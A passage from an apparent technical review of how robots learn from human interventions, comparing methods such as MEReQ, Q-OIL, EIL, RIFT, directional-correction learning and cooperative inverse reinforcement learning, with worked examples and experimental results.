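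MEReQ compares what the person does while in control with what the current policy would do over the same length of time. If the person spends more time in the right-hand lane than the policy would, MEReQ raises the weight on that lane. The designer doesn't need to know the reward behind the prior policy, because MEReQ assumes that this policy is Boltzmann-rational, so its action probabilities already reflect how valuable each action was under the original reward.

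The table shows how many steps of human control each method needed before the person intervened less than 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues ran three trials per method.

| Method | Keeping a car in the right-hand lane | Pushing a bottle near its base |
|---|---|---|
| MEReQ | 654 | 423 |
| Infer the whole reward, starting from the prior policy | 1,270 | 564 |
| Infer the whole reward, starting from a random policy | 2,482 | 879 |

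These tasks suit the method very well because in each one the person disagreed with the prior policy about a single thing, and the designers had included a feature for it. If nobody corrects a fault in the prior policy, MEReQ gets no data showing that the fault should be removed. The method also treats the earlier part of each uninterrupted stretch as good enough to learn from. This assumption made training more stable, but it depends on people stepping in fairly soon after they notice a problem.

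### Treating corrections as suggestions

The methods so far all assume, to some extent, that the person's correction shows what the robot should do. Teegavarapu and colleagues developed Q-OIL after finding that people's corrections are often poor. It encourages the robot to try what the person did, then checks whether that helps. This check requires a separate signal of success, such as a reward of 1 when the peg is in the hole.

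The software gives a small bonus, 0.025 in most of the experiments, to each step under human control. An ordinary reinforcement learner would pass this bonus back to the earlier steps that got the robot into trouble, just as RLIF passes back its penalty. With the experiments' discount of 1% per step, a takeover lasting 20 steps could add about 0.45 to the value of the step just before it. The robot would then be rewarded for getting stuck and waiting for help.

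Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value:

task value = task reward + discount × next task value

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + discount × next task value

The robot chooses actions using the optimistic value. Because both formulas end with the task value, the bonus affects only the action that earned it, not the steps before the takeover. The robot therefore tends to try the person's action, but can drop it if it turns out to be much worse than another. The bonus has less influence as interventions become rarer. The software also trains the robot to copy corrections, but with a low weight.

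Teegavarapu and colleagues compared Q-OIL with methods based on several of the other readings. In the first tests, simulated overseers stepped in when progress stalled, and Q-OIL had the highest success rates. Then four people each supervised six versions of the learner on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. The table leaves out the sixth version, Q-OIL without copying.

| Method | How it uses an intervention | Result with the four people |
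|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies the person's actions | Learned, but less well than Q-OIL |
| RLIF | Penalises the robot's last step | Failed to learn in the time allowed |
| HIL | Stores the person's actions with all other experience | Failed to learn in the time allowed |
| BC+RL | Copies the person's actions and learns from the task reward | Learned, but less well than Q-OIL |
| PVP | Learns to value the person's actions above the robot's | Not tested with people |
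| Q-OIL | Does the same as BC+RL and adds the bonus | Highest success rate |

The methods had only 8,000 steps for one task and 12,000 for the other. Luo and colleagues had trained a real arm successfully with RLIF, so this result shows that RLIF was slow here, not that it can't work. HG-DAgger was also at a disadvantage because it doesn't use the task reward. The most useful comparison for judging how to interpret an intervention is between Q-OIL and BC+RL, which differ only in the bonus.

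Teegavarapu and colleagues repeated this comparison on two tasks with a real two-armed robot. They started with a vision-language-action model and trained a smaller network to adjust its movements. In the first task, the robot had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 50% of 30 attempts with Q-OIL and in none with BC+RL. In the second, it had to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, and it succeeded in 70% of 10 attempts with Q-OIL and 30% with BC+RL. Q-OIL also required fewer takeovers during training, for example 17 on the backpack task, compared with 36 for BC+RL.

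The difference in the backpack task is too large to be luck in the test attempts. The coffee result is much weaker, because two equally good robots would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. The paper also gives takeover counts for only one training run per method, and another run might have given different counts. Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL and ran all these tests themselves, so a repeat by another laboratory would be useful.

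Even if the results hold up, they show that Q-OIL is good at learning tasks whose goal the designer has already specified. It may be much worse at learning what else the person wants. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the mug, and the owner's detour round the laptop takes 30 steps instead of the direct route's 20. At a discount of 1% per step, the detour is worth about 0.74 at the start and the direct route about 0.82. A bonus of 0.025 is too small to make up the difference. Only the weak copying term would push the robot towards the detour, so the robot might well go back to carrying coffee over the laptop.

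## Should an intervention be read as a constraint?

If the robot treats the owner's push as a constraint instead of a suggestion, it may deliver the mug in any way that doesn't repeat what the owner rejected.

A designer can apply the constraint to the robot's behaviour, banning the route over the laptop, or to its estimate of the owner's reward function, discarding every reward function under which that route would have been best. In the earlier mug example, that route is best only if w, the weight on the laptop's exposure, is below 0.5, so the robot would discard all values of w below 0.5.

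The two constraints have different effects if somebody moves the laptop. A ban on the old route no longer protects it, but a robot that has learned that w is above 0.5 will go round the laptop in its new place. However, if the owner was instead protecting a sleeping cat, the ban keeps the coffee away from the cat for as long as the cat stays there, while the robot that revised w has learned something false about laptops.

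### Good enough and not good enough

Spencer and colleagues developed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), a method for constraining behaviour. They assume that in each state the overseer considers some actions good enough, including some the overseer wouldn't have chosen. The overseer leaves the robot alone while it keeps to these actions, and takes over to steer it back when it departs from them.

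The robot assigns a cost to each action in each state and takes the cheapest one. It learns costs that meet three conditions as nearly as possible:

cost of an uncorrected action ≤ 0

cost of an action shortly before a takeover > 0

cost of the person's action < cost of any other action in that state

The first two conditions only sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The third applies the demonstration reading to what the person does while in control. Training penalises each broken condition in proportion to how badly the costs break it, so one mistaken takeover doesn't determine the outcome if many other records contradict it.

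The designer has to decide what "shortly before" means. Spencer and colleagues used the last 15 steps, about three metres of driving for their small car. The car planned 15 steps ahead, so it had usually been planning the bad move for about that long before a takeover. Zhu and colleagues got poor results when they marked 30 steps as bad, so the right number probably depends on the task. The designer can also count the start of the takeover as bad, since the person is still getting out of trouble. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes the bad period in EIL as lasting until shortly before the person hands back control. Spencer and colleagues ended it at the takeover, which worked well with a skilled driver.

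A small example shows what the first two conditions add to copying. A robot can turn left, which leads to trouble, or right, which is safe. Whenever it turns left, the expert takes over and demonstrates the recovery. A robot that always turns left and then recovers perfectly has copied the expert without error, so copying alone would not correct the left turn. EIL also marks the left turn as bad, which favors turning right.

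Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car. In simulation, with a program as the expert, EIL learned faster than three methods that only copy the expert, whether the researchers counted the expert's steps or all steps. They then had one person train the real car to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. The table shows how many steps each method needed and how jerky the steering was at the end of training.

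| Method | Steps under human control | Steps in total | Jerkiness of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying full demonstrations | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Copying corrections (HG-DAgger) | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| The person driving | – | – | 0.0114 |

On the real car, copying corrections stopped the collisions sooner and took half as many steps in total as EIL, but EIL drove more smoothly. The copying method learned mostly from the corrections, which were largely jerky recoveries, while EIL also learned from the smooth stretches where the person did not intervene. The test involved only one person and one corner, so it is only modest evidence for EIL.

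EIL also depends on the overseer applying the same standard throughout. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a simulated racing game, where the overseer was a neural network that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. The researchers think a novice human overseer might have a similar effect. In 2020 they planned a user study of less consistent experts, but the 2021 paper reports only this simulated test.

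Another simulation varied how strict the overseer was. A very strict overseer stepped in so often that the car saw few of its own mistakes, and a very lenient one gave it almost nothing to learn from. The car learned best from an overseer in between.

### The geometry of avoiding interventions

Pronovost and colleagues explain mathematically why strictness matters so much. They describe a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. The expected number of interventions is then a simple sum:

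expected interventions = sum over all state-action pairs of (how often the policy visits the pair × the chance that the overseer steps in there)

This sum is linear, meaning that if one policy visits a pair twice as often as another, that pair contributes twice as many interventions.

If we treat each of the mug's three routes as a single action, we can describe a policy by how often it takes route A over the laptop, route B past its edge and route C well clear of it. The three shares add up to one, so every policy is a point in a triangle. The corners are the policies that always take the same route, and the other points are policies that mix routes.

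If the owner steps in on 90% of trips along A and never on B or C, the expected number of interventions per trip is 0.9 times the share of trips that take A. It falls steadily as the policy moves away from corner A and is zero along the whole edge between B and C, so infinitely many policies avoid interventions with this lenient owner. If a strict owner steps in on everything except B, only the policy at corner B avoids them.

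A real task has far more dimensions than a triangle, but the same argument works. If a robot can achieve two patterns of visits, it can also achieve any mixture of them, as long as its policy can involve chance. The possible patterns therefore form a convex shape with flat sides. A linear quantity always has its lowest value on a corner, an edge or a larger flat side of such a shape, each of which is called a *face*. The policies with the fewest interventions make up one face, and its size depends largely on how strict the overseer is.

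In longer tasks, the face can also exclude actions that the overseer would never stop. For example, if the arm swings towards the laptop too fast to brake, the overseer may not intervene on the swing itself but is sure to intervene later.

A large face is only a problem if some of the policies on it are bad. Pronovost and colleagues therefore measure how informative an overseer is by the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies on the face. For an owner with w = 2, route B has a reward of −4 and route C a reward of −3, so the robot can lose at most one unit. Suppose a fourth option is to hover at the edge of the desk and never deliver the coffee, with a reward of −6. This owner never interrupts a hovering arm, so hovering is also on the face, and the robot can lose three units.

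The simulated lander from earlier had the same problem, because landing gently and staying in the air both avoided the penalties. RLIF, the penalty method, slightly favours varied actions to help with exploration. Once the lander avoids the penalties, this is the only remaining influence on its training, and it doesn't favour landing. The landers trained with RLIF also behaved quite differently from one training run to the next.

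A strict overseer leaves the robot with a single policy, the overseer's own, so the robot can't improve on it. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) illustrates this with a simulated car driving behind another vehicle. When the overseer, a driving program, took over whenever the car chose a different action from its own, the car kept following. When the program took over only if its own action had a higher value, the car learned to overtake.

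### Choosing among the policies that remain

If the overseer is lenient, the robot needs some other way to choose from the face. Pronovost and colleagues' method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), chooses a policy close to the prior policy. It tries to maximise:

−(expected interventions) − ω × (distance from the prior policy)

The number ω sets how much influence the prior policy has. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

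Suppose the mug robot's prior policy takes A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, and the owner steps in every time it takes A. As ω approaches zero, RIFT stops taking A and keeps the two-to-one ratio between B and C, so it takes B 67% of the time and C 33%. RLIF would take each half the time, because it has no information favouring either. With ω at 1, RIFT would still take A 46% of the time, so ω has to be small for the interventions to work as a constraint.

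RIFT gives the robot the same reward of −1 for an intervention as RLIF does, but it also penalizes distance from the prior policy, so it scores some of the remaining policies higher than others. In theory, this means RIFT can't make interventions more frequent than they were under the prior policy. The prior policy incurs no distance penalty, so another policy can score higher only by causing fewer interventions. RLIF lacks this guarantee, because a strong enough preference for varied actions can make a fairly good policy err more often.

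If RIFT treats a stop as the end of the task, the robot loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. In one test, this loss alone taught the lander to avoid interventions at the expense of landing, even though the researchers had set the penalty to zero. They therefore end the run at a stop but still count the value of the state the lander had reached.

Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with RLIF on the lander and two simulated walking and running robots, using overseers of different strictness and prior policies of different quality. RIFT did better across these settings, especially when the overseer was lenient and the prior policy was good. The results changed little when they varied ω by a factor of ten or more.

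RIFT's advantage was largest when interventions came very late. Without a delay, the lander succeeded 62% of the time with RLIF and 99% with RIFT. With a 32-step delay, RLIF's success rate fell to 1%, while RIFT's stayed at 99%. RLIF learns only from the misplaced penalties, but RIFT can still rely on a prior policy that contains some information about landing.

RIFT tolerated missed interventions almost as well. When the overseer missed 99% of the steps that called for intervention, RIFT succeeded 95% of the time, against 20% for RLIF. False alarms did more harm because each one ended the run, so nothing that would have followed could be observed. When a successful landing had a 98% chance of being interrupted by mistake, RIFT succeeded 78% of the time and RLIF 43%. At 99%, they performed about the same (61% and 59%).

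In a further test, the overseer also stopped some descents that an expert pilot would have made. RIFT learned to descend more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. So the lander isn't limited to what the prior policy could already do. However, when the overseer considered only sideways movement, some landers trained with RIFT crashed, because the overseer had never intervened to prevent a hard landing.

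Pronovost and colleagues also built a case in which RIFT should fail. They trained a prior policy from scratch using only the penalties for interventions, so it contained no other information about the task. It landed successfully nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate. If the prior policy chooses actions completely at random, RIFT is the same as RLIF.

They prove that no rule for choosing from the face works for every overseer. If at least two patterns of visits remain, then whichever one the rule picks, another would have been better under some reward function. Staying close to the prior policy is therefore a guess that it already reflects some of what the person wants. The guess was good in most of these experiments because the researchers had made the prior policies by copying an optimal policy. The lander learned how to land from demonstrations, and the interventions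 removed some of its faults. As with MEReQ, a fault that the overseer never interrupts is likely to stay.

No human subjects took part. Pronovost and colleagues argue that simulation is better for testing their theory because it is hard to control exactly when a person intervenes. As a result, the figures above describe simulated overseers that follow a fixed rule, with delays and errors that the researchers added.

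### Cutting the space of rewards

A constraint on rewards can give the robot more information, because it applies wherever the same features appear. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that uses the direction of a push but not its size.

They ignore the size of a push because people easily push too far. If the mug is 2 centimetres too close to the laptop, a push of 3 centimetres improves the path, but a push of 5 leaves the mug 3 centimetres too far away, which is worse than before. Both pushes are in the right direction. The closer the robot is to the path the person wants, the harder it is to push by a suitable amount. A direction counts as right if it is within 90 degrees of the one that would improve the path fastest, so half of all possible directions count.

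The robot can turn such a push into a cut through the space of possible reward weights. Its current path is the best one for its current guess, so if that guess were right, no small push could improve the path. The person evidently thinks the push does improve it. The weights that agree with the person lie on one side of a boundary that passes exactly through the current guess, and the robot discards everything on the other side. It then takes a new guess from the middle of what remains. (More precisely, it finds the largest ellipse that fits inside the remaining region, or the equivalent shape in more dimensions, and uses its centre.)

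Here is an example with two weights, s for distance to the side of the laptop and h for height above the desk:

reward = s × side + h × height − ½ × (side² + height²)

With this reward, the best path is s centimetres to the side and h centimetres high. The robot knows only that both weights are between 0 and 20, so the possibilities form a square. Its first guess is the middle of that square. The owner wants s = 16 and h = 4.

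| Robot's path (side, height) | Owner's push | What the robot learns | Share of the square left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm, 10 cm | Away from the laptop | s is above 10 | 1/2 |
| 15 cm, 10 cm | Down | h is below 10 | 1/4 |
| 15 cm, 5 cm | Away and down equally | s − h is above 10 | 1/8 |

The remaining region is a triangle, and its middle gives a path 16.7 centimetres to the side and 3.3 centimetres high. After three pushes, the robot is within a centimetre of what the owner wants, without using the size of any push.

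Jin and colleagues state that with r weights, each push removes at least 1/r of the remaining region. This can't be exactly right for two weights, because a cut through the middle of a triangle can leave five ninths of it, which is more than half. The region still shrinks with every push, but it may shrink slowly when there are many weights. One of their tasks has seven weights, and under the stated bound a fifth of the original region could remain after ten pushes.

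Seventeen volunteers tested the method in two computer games, using a keyboard to teach a robot arm to avoid an obstacle and a drone to fly through a gate. Jin and colleagues compared the method with an update rule like that of Losey and colleagues, which uses the size of each correction.

| | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: successful rounds | 98% | 80% |
| Robot arm: corrections per successful round | 3.7 | 11.2 |
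| Drone: successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Drone: corrections per successful round | 3.3 | 12.2 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the keyboard probably favoured the new method. A key conveys direction naturally, whereas people had to show the size of a correction by how long they held the key down, which is much less natural than pushing an arm harder. The games also required only a path that cleared the obstacle, and in simulations the path became correct well before the weights did. The study therefore shows that people could quickly get the robot to do the task, but not how accurately it had learned what they wanted.

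A novice also used three corrections to teach a real drone to fly through a gate. On the third flight, the drone came too close to the gate and stopped automatically, but the novice had already corrected it, so the software could still use the correction.

### What one mistake does

Hard cuts are efficient because the robot never reconsiders what it has discarded, but this becomes a serious problem if a push is wrong. Suppose the owner's hand slips on the second push in the example and moves the mug up instead of down. The robot concludes that h is above 10 and discards the true value of 4. On the next trip, it carries the mug 15 centimetres above the desk. Each time the owner pushes the mug down, the robot tries a lower height, first 12.5 centimetres, then 11.25, but it will never go below 10.

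*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses similar cuts for comparisons between two paths. A true preference always keeps the true reward in the remaining region, but a false one may exclude it.

Jin and colleagues address this by averaging several pushes before making a cut, so that only the average has to have the right direction. Two pushes down and an equally strong slip upwards would still average to a push down. Averaging helps with random slips but not with an owner who changes their mind. If the owner pushes the mug round the near side of the laptop on one trip and round the far side on the next, the pushes are corrections towards two different paths, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may then fail.

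A softer alternative makes the discarded weights unlikely instead of impossible. Under the Boltzmann-rational formula, a slip lowers the probability of the true weights, but later pushes can raise it again. Ngui and colleagues also mention StROL, a method that adjusts how the robot learns so that noisy or poor corrections do less harm. With a softer rule, however, the robot needs more pushes to become equally sure of a correct conclusion.

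A mistaken ban on behaviour can be less serious. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, studied robots that learn from a task reward while an overseer uses an emergency stop to keep them out of certain states. If an expert would never enter those states, the ban costs nothing, in the sense that the best policy still available is at least as good as the expert's. If the overseer bans some useful states by mistake, they prove that:

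loss compared with the expert ≤ number of steps × total chance that the expert would visit each wrongly banned state

The reward is at most 1 per step. In a 100-step task, if the expert would enter any wrongly banned state on only 2% of runs, the best remaining policy scores at most 2 points less than the expert, out of a possible 100. This limit is small only when the expert rarely enters the wrongly banned states. If the overseer wrongly bans a state that every good route passes through, the robot could lose all 100 points under the formula.

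## Should an intervention be read as a message to the learner?

Someone teaching a child to tie her shoes slows down, exaggerates the loops and repeats the hard part to help her learn, even though this doesn't get the shoe tied any faster. If the mug's owner knows that the robot learns from pushes, they might likewise choose a push partly for what it will teach the robot. The robot could then learn from the pushes they decided against as well as the one they gave.

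Shafto, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning from others*, show what a learner gains by knowing that someone is teaching. In one example, Bob presses both buttons on a box and a light comes on. The light might need button A, button B or both, and the event fits all three equally well. If Bob knows how the box works and just wanted the light on, "both" becomes more likely, because otherwise he could have pressed a single button. If he picks at random among the presses that would work, the probability that the light needs both buttons is one half, against one quarter for each button alone. If Bob is teaching, "both" is almost certain, since a teacher who knew that one button was enough would have pressed only that button.

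In another example, Tim pulls a knob on a complicated toy, the toy squeaks, and he stops. If he pulled the knob just because he likes the squeak, the toy may well do other things. If he is teaching you how the toy works, it probably does nothing else, since he would have shown you if it did. So what Tim leaves out is evidence about the toy only if he is trying to show you everything that matters.

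The same goes for a push that moves the mug both upwards and sideways. If the owner is teaching, height and distance from the laptop probably both matter. If they were just getting the mug out of the way, the upward movement could be an accident.

### A model of showing

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues start from an observer who doesn't know that anyone is teaching. This observer sees a path and works out the reward function by inverse planning, assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational and is only doing the task:

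P(reward | path) ∝ P(path | reward, just doing the task) × P(reward)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The teacher imagines this observer and favours paths that would lead them to the right answer:

P(teacher shows path | reward) ∝ P(reward | path)^α

The teacher chooses at random if α is 0 and always chooses the clearest path if α is very large. Suppose a teacher wants to explain even numbers with three examples. The sets 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 both fit, but the teacher would choose the second because the first might suggest that "even number" means the number 2.

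A learner who realises that they are being taught can go one step further and replace the first formula's probabilities with the teacher's:

P(reward | path, teaching) ∝ P(teacher shows path | reward) × P(reward)

In the mug example, this step raised the probability of w = 0.75 from 0.45 to 0.84, without any new evidence.

### Do people teach this way?

Ho and colleagues first tested the model with 59 people moving around a small grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, and the other earned one based on how well a partner did after watching their paths. If the goal was in the upper right and another possible goal was in the lower right, going up first made the destination clearer than going right first. The group showing a partner chose the clearer route an average of 1.82 times per goal, compared with 1.05 for the group only doing the task.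 The showing group also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model hadn't predicted.

In the second experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe. Half of them also knew that a partner would watch them and then have to cross a different grid. This half wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and sometimes looped between two colours. They revisited squares 1.38 times per round, compared with 0.10 times for the others.

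Extra steps carried no penalty, so both groups earned about the same number of points despite the detours. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task, inferred the rewards more accurately from the showing group's paths than from the other group's. The learner can therefore benefit from the teaching without knowing that the person is teaching.

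In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) then tested whether human observers learn more when they know a demonstrator is trying to communicate. They showed the coloured-tile paths to new participants and told some of them that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Seeing paths from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, while being told about the communication multiplied them by only 1.14. If observers would otherwise be right 80% of the time, these effects would raise that to about 86% and 82%. But being told raised observers' confidence by about as much as seeing the showing group's paths did.

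In another experiment, teaching did mean risking points. Eighty people crossed a grid where they lost one point for each step and ten for landing on a red tile. Green tiles sometimes threw the player forward two squares, which could carry them over a red tile. The green tiles worked three times in four on some rounds and once in four on others. People who had to show a partner which kind of round they were playing made more jumps, and a larger share of those jumps risked landing on red. A risky jump is informative even if it fails, because nobody would try it unless they expected it to work, but an observer learns this only by asking why the player took the risk.

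The researchers showed these paths to 320 observers. The showing group's paths more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but telling observers that the player was communicating made no difference (p = 0.90). Ho and colleagues suggest that observers had little room to improve, since they had only two answers to choose from.

Knowing about the communication mattered more in some studies of children analysed with the same model. In one by Király and colleagues, infants watched an adult who turned on a light by touching it with their head. The adult's hands were either free or busy holding a blanket. An adult with free hands could have used them, so using the head looks deliberate. Infants copied the head movement more often if the hands had been free, but the researchers found this difference only when the adult had first got the infant's attention.

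### Machines that expect to be taught

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) built this kind of teaching into a theory of how machines should learn what people want. It describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though nobody has told them to.

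"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that the person's best move may differ from that of an expert who ignores the robot. In its example, the person makes two office supplies while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. The expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that the person prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 at first, but the robot concludes that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

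Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that watches someone drive it around a map and then has to act alone. An expert drove straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A simulated teacher visited the other good places too. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the teacher's demonstrations, even though it assumed it was watching an expert. It learned best when it expected the person to make some mistakes. If a robot expects perfection, many reward functions predict the same path, so the person can't signal which one is right.

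A robot that expects to be taught can also learn from someone doing nothing. In an example from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), a person wants soup, but the robot helping them thinks they want salad. The person waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects ordinary expert behaviour learns too little from this and fails to make the soup. A robot that expects to be taught infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, so it switches to soup.

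The table shows how often simulated pairs cooked the correct recipe out of four. In the first column of results, the person acted as an expert and the robot assumed they were doing so. In the second, the person took the robot's beliefs into account and the robot expected them to.

| How reliably the person chooses | Expert and observer | Teacher and learner |
|---|---|---|
| Low (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
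| Medium (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| High (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

These gains are large, but the person and the robot both change between the two columns, so the results don't show how much the robot's expectation contributed. The simulated person also behaves exactly as the robot expects. Even two players who reason well could misunderstand each other. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person pressing a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. Using the blue button to request red objects would work just as well if both players expected it. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but it is much less clear what that would be for pushing a robot arm.

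Later work made these methods more practical without testing that assumption. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve the game, and the solutions to larger problems also included teaching. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a teacher that checks the learner's current behavior before choosing the next demonstration. In a driving simulator, the learner improved much faster than with randomly chosen demonstrations. An overseer also sees the machine's mistakes before stepping in, but these teachers were algorithms that calculated which demonstration would help most.

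### The cost of expecting a teacher

The main objection is that the robot may be wrong about whether the person is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call people *literal* if they simply pursue their objective and *pedagogic* if they choose actions to teach the robot that objective. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching.

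Suppose a robot starts with a 50% probability that it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass isn't allowed, both take the pavement.

The person takes the pavement. The literal robot then gives a probability of one third to grass being allowed, and the pedagogic robot gives it zero. If the person was teaching, the literal robot is less certain than it could be, but its best guess is right. If the person wasn't teaching, the pedagogic robot's certainty is unjustified, and it will be wrong a third of the time. The literal robot makes the same best guess but remains uncertain enough to ask.

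Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly expecting a person to teach is at least as bad for a robot's results as failing to expect teaching when it happens. They assume that each robot does as well as possible with the kind of person it expects, and that teaching a literal robot, which doesn't expect teaching, never makes the result worse. If a person who is teaching a literal robot stops, the result therefore can't improve. If the robot then starts to expect teaching, the result again can't improve, because the literal robot was already the best one for a person who isn't teaching.

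With a person who teaches exactly as expected, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one. Whether a robot should be literal or pedagogic therefore depends on how often people teach and how closely they follow the model.

To find out, Milli and Dragan gave both robots the coloured-tile demonstrations from *Showing versus Doing*. As the proof implies, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were showing the task, although this difference wasn't significant. This fits the results for human observers, who learned more from better demonstrations than from being told that someone was communicating.

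One reason is that not everyone teaches when asked to. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the people in the showing group better, and the literal model described the rest better. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so the real people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

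A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately does not necessarily help a robot infer what they want. A half-and-half mixture of the two kinds of behaviour predicted the demonstrations much better than either alone, but a robot that used it inferred the rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan also construct a case where the model that predicts behaviour better leads to worse conclusions about what people want. In that case, however, the robot also starts by wrongly treating two objectives as equally likely when one is twice as common, and the less accurate model happens to compensate for this error. With the correct starting probabilities, the more accurate model leads to better conclusions.

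### From demonstrations to interventions

In these experiments, people gave complete demonstrations and had time to think about them. An overseer usually steps in because something is going wrong, and has to fix it as well as teach. The office-supplies example suggests that teaching is worthwhile when the overseer gives up little now and the robot will use the lesson many times. Someone using a robot for one afternoon has little reason to teach it, and someone whose laptop is about to get wet has no time.

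A hurried rescue is therefore a bad candidate for reading as a message. Suppose an owner cares a great deal about the laptop but grabs the arm holding the mug too late to move it beyond the middle route. A literal robot that wrongly thinks the widest route was available gives a probability of only 0.29 to the owner caring that much. If the robot also assumes the owner is teaching it, the probability falls to 0.10, because a careful teacher would have shown the widest route.

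The owner is more plausibly teaching if they push the arm while the mug is nowhere near anything fragile, or push it much further than necessary. But an exaggerated push may also be a clumsy one. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that people find it hard to control all the joints of a robot arm precisely enough to indicate an exact motion. The push may also be the first step in a plan, as when the people in the study by Li and colleagues pulled one robot arm out of the way before restoring the shape of the bag with the other. Repetition is ambiguous too, since an owner may repeat a push only because the robot ignored it.

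Losey and colleagues describe pushing a robot as a way to teach it an objective, but they don't assume that people choose the most informative push. They regard ordinary users as imperfect teachers and try to design learning rules that suit how they behave. They also mention an alternative, which is to have the robot advise people on how to give better corrections.

The kind of intervention may be a better clue to the teacher's meaning than its size. Ho, Littman and Austerweil examine how people teach by intervening, as when a dog owner moves the dog to the right bowl or a coach interrupts a tennis player. A teacher can *undo* a mistake by putting the learner back where it was, or *correct* it by putting the learner where the right action would have led. They can also start the learner near the end of the task and gradually move the starting point back.

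If the owner only wants the mug delivered, correcting the arm is usually the quickest intervention. Undoing its movement takes longer because the arm has to cover the same ground again and may make the same mistake. If the owner lifts the arm back to its starting point and lets go, they probably want to see whether it can do better. The robot can take this as a sign that the first attempt was wrong, but shouldn't conclude that the owner wants the mug at the starting point.

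No study seems to have directly compared people correcting a robot to teach it with people correcting it only to finish the task. The study of weak and strong robots by Wang and colleagues couldn't separate the two motives, because every participant believed both that the robot was learning and that they would earn more if it succeeded. A fairly simple way to separate them would be to tell half the participants that the robot will forget everything after each trial, then compare when people in each group step in, how far they move the arm and when they let go. Until someone does this, we can only guess that people exaggerate corrections the way they exaggerate demonstrations.

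A robot could try to judge from a person's behaviour whether they are teaching. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that was initially unsure whether it was being taught, and it rated the showing groups' paths as more deliberately informative than the others. This judgement might be harder to make from a one-second push, which provides much less evidence than a walk across a grid.

Speech makes the intention to communicate clearer. Saying "keep away from the laptop" affects the arm only if the robot interprets the words, so a person who says it must be trying to communicate. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines physical corrections with what the person says about them. In a robot-arm task where avoiding an obstacle conflicted with reaching the goal, the average error in the reward weights was 0.102 when the robot learned from physical corrections alone and 0.044 when it also used language.

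A version that updated the weights from language alone did just as well, with an error of 0.043, but its language model also received a detailed description of the physical correction. The result therefore suggests that words help the robot infer which effect of the push the person cared about, but it doesn't show that words can replace a push. The averages cover only six spoken instructions per method, and the test doesn't show whether people push differently when they can also speak.

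Words also have a weakness, because they depend on the teacher and the learner perceiving the same things. *Show or Tell?* (2020) tested this with a cooperative teaching game in which the two players sometimes perceived things differently. This mismatch harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey subtle information. A robot that hasn't detected the laptop can't do much with "keep away from the laptop", but a person can still push the robot to move the coffee away from the laptop this time.

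## When does a takeover reveal a belief or a cost and not a preference?

An owner might push the robot's arm away from the laptop just before it would have turned away anyway. The owner wanted the same movement the robot was about to make, so the push shows that they didn't expect the robot to turn, not that they disagreed about the laptop. Another owner might trust the robot completely but grab the mug because they are late for a meeting and that is quicker.

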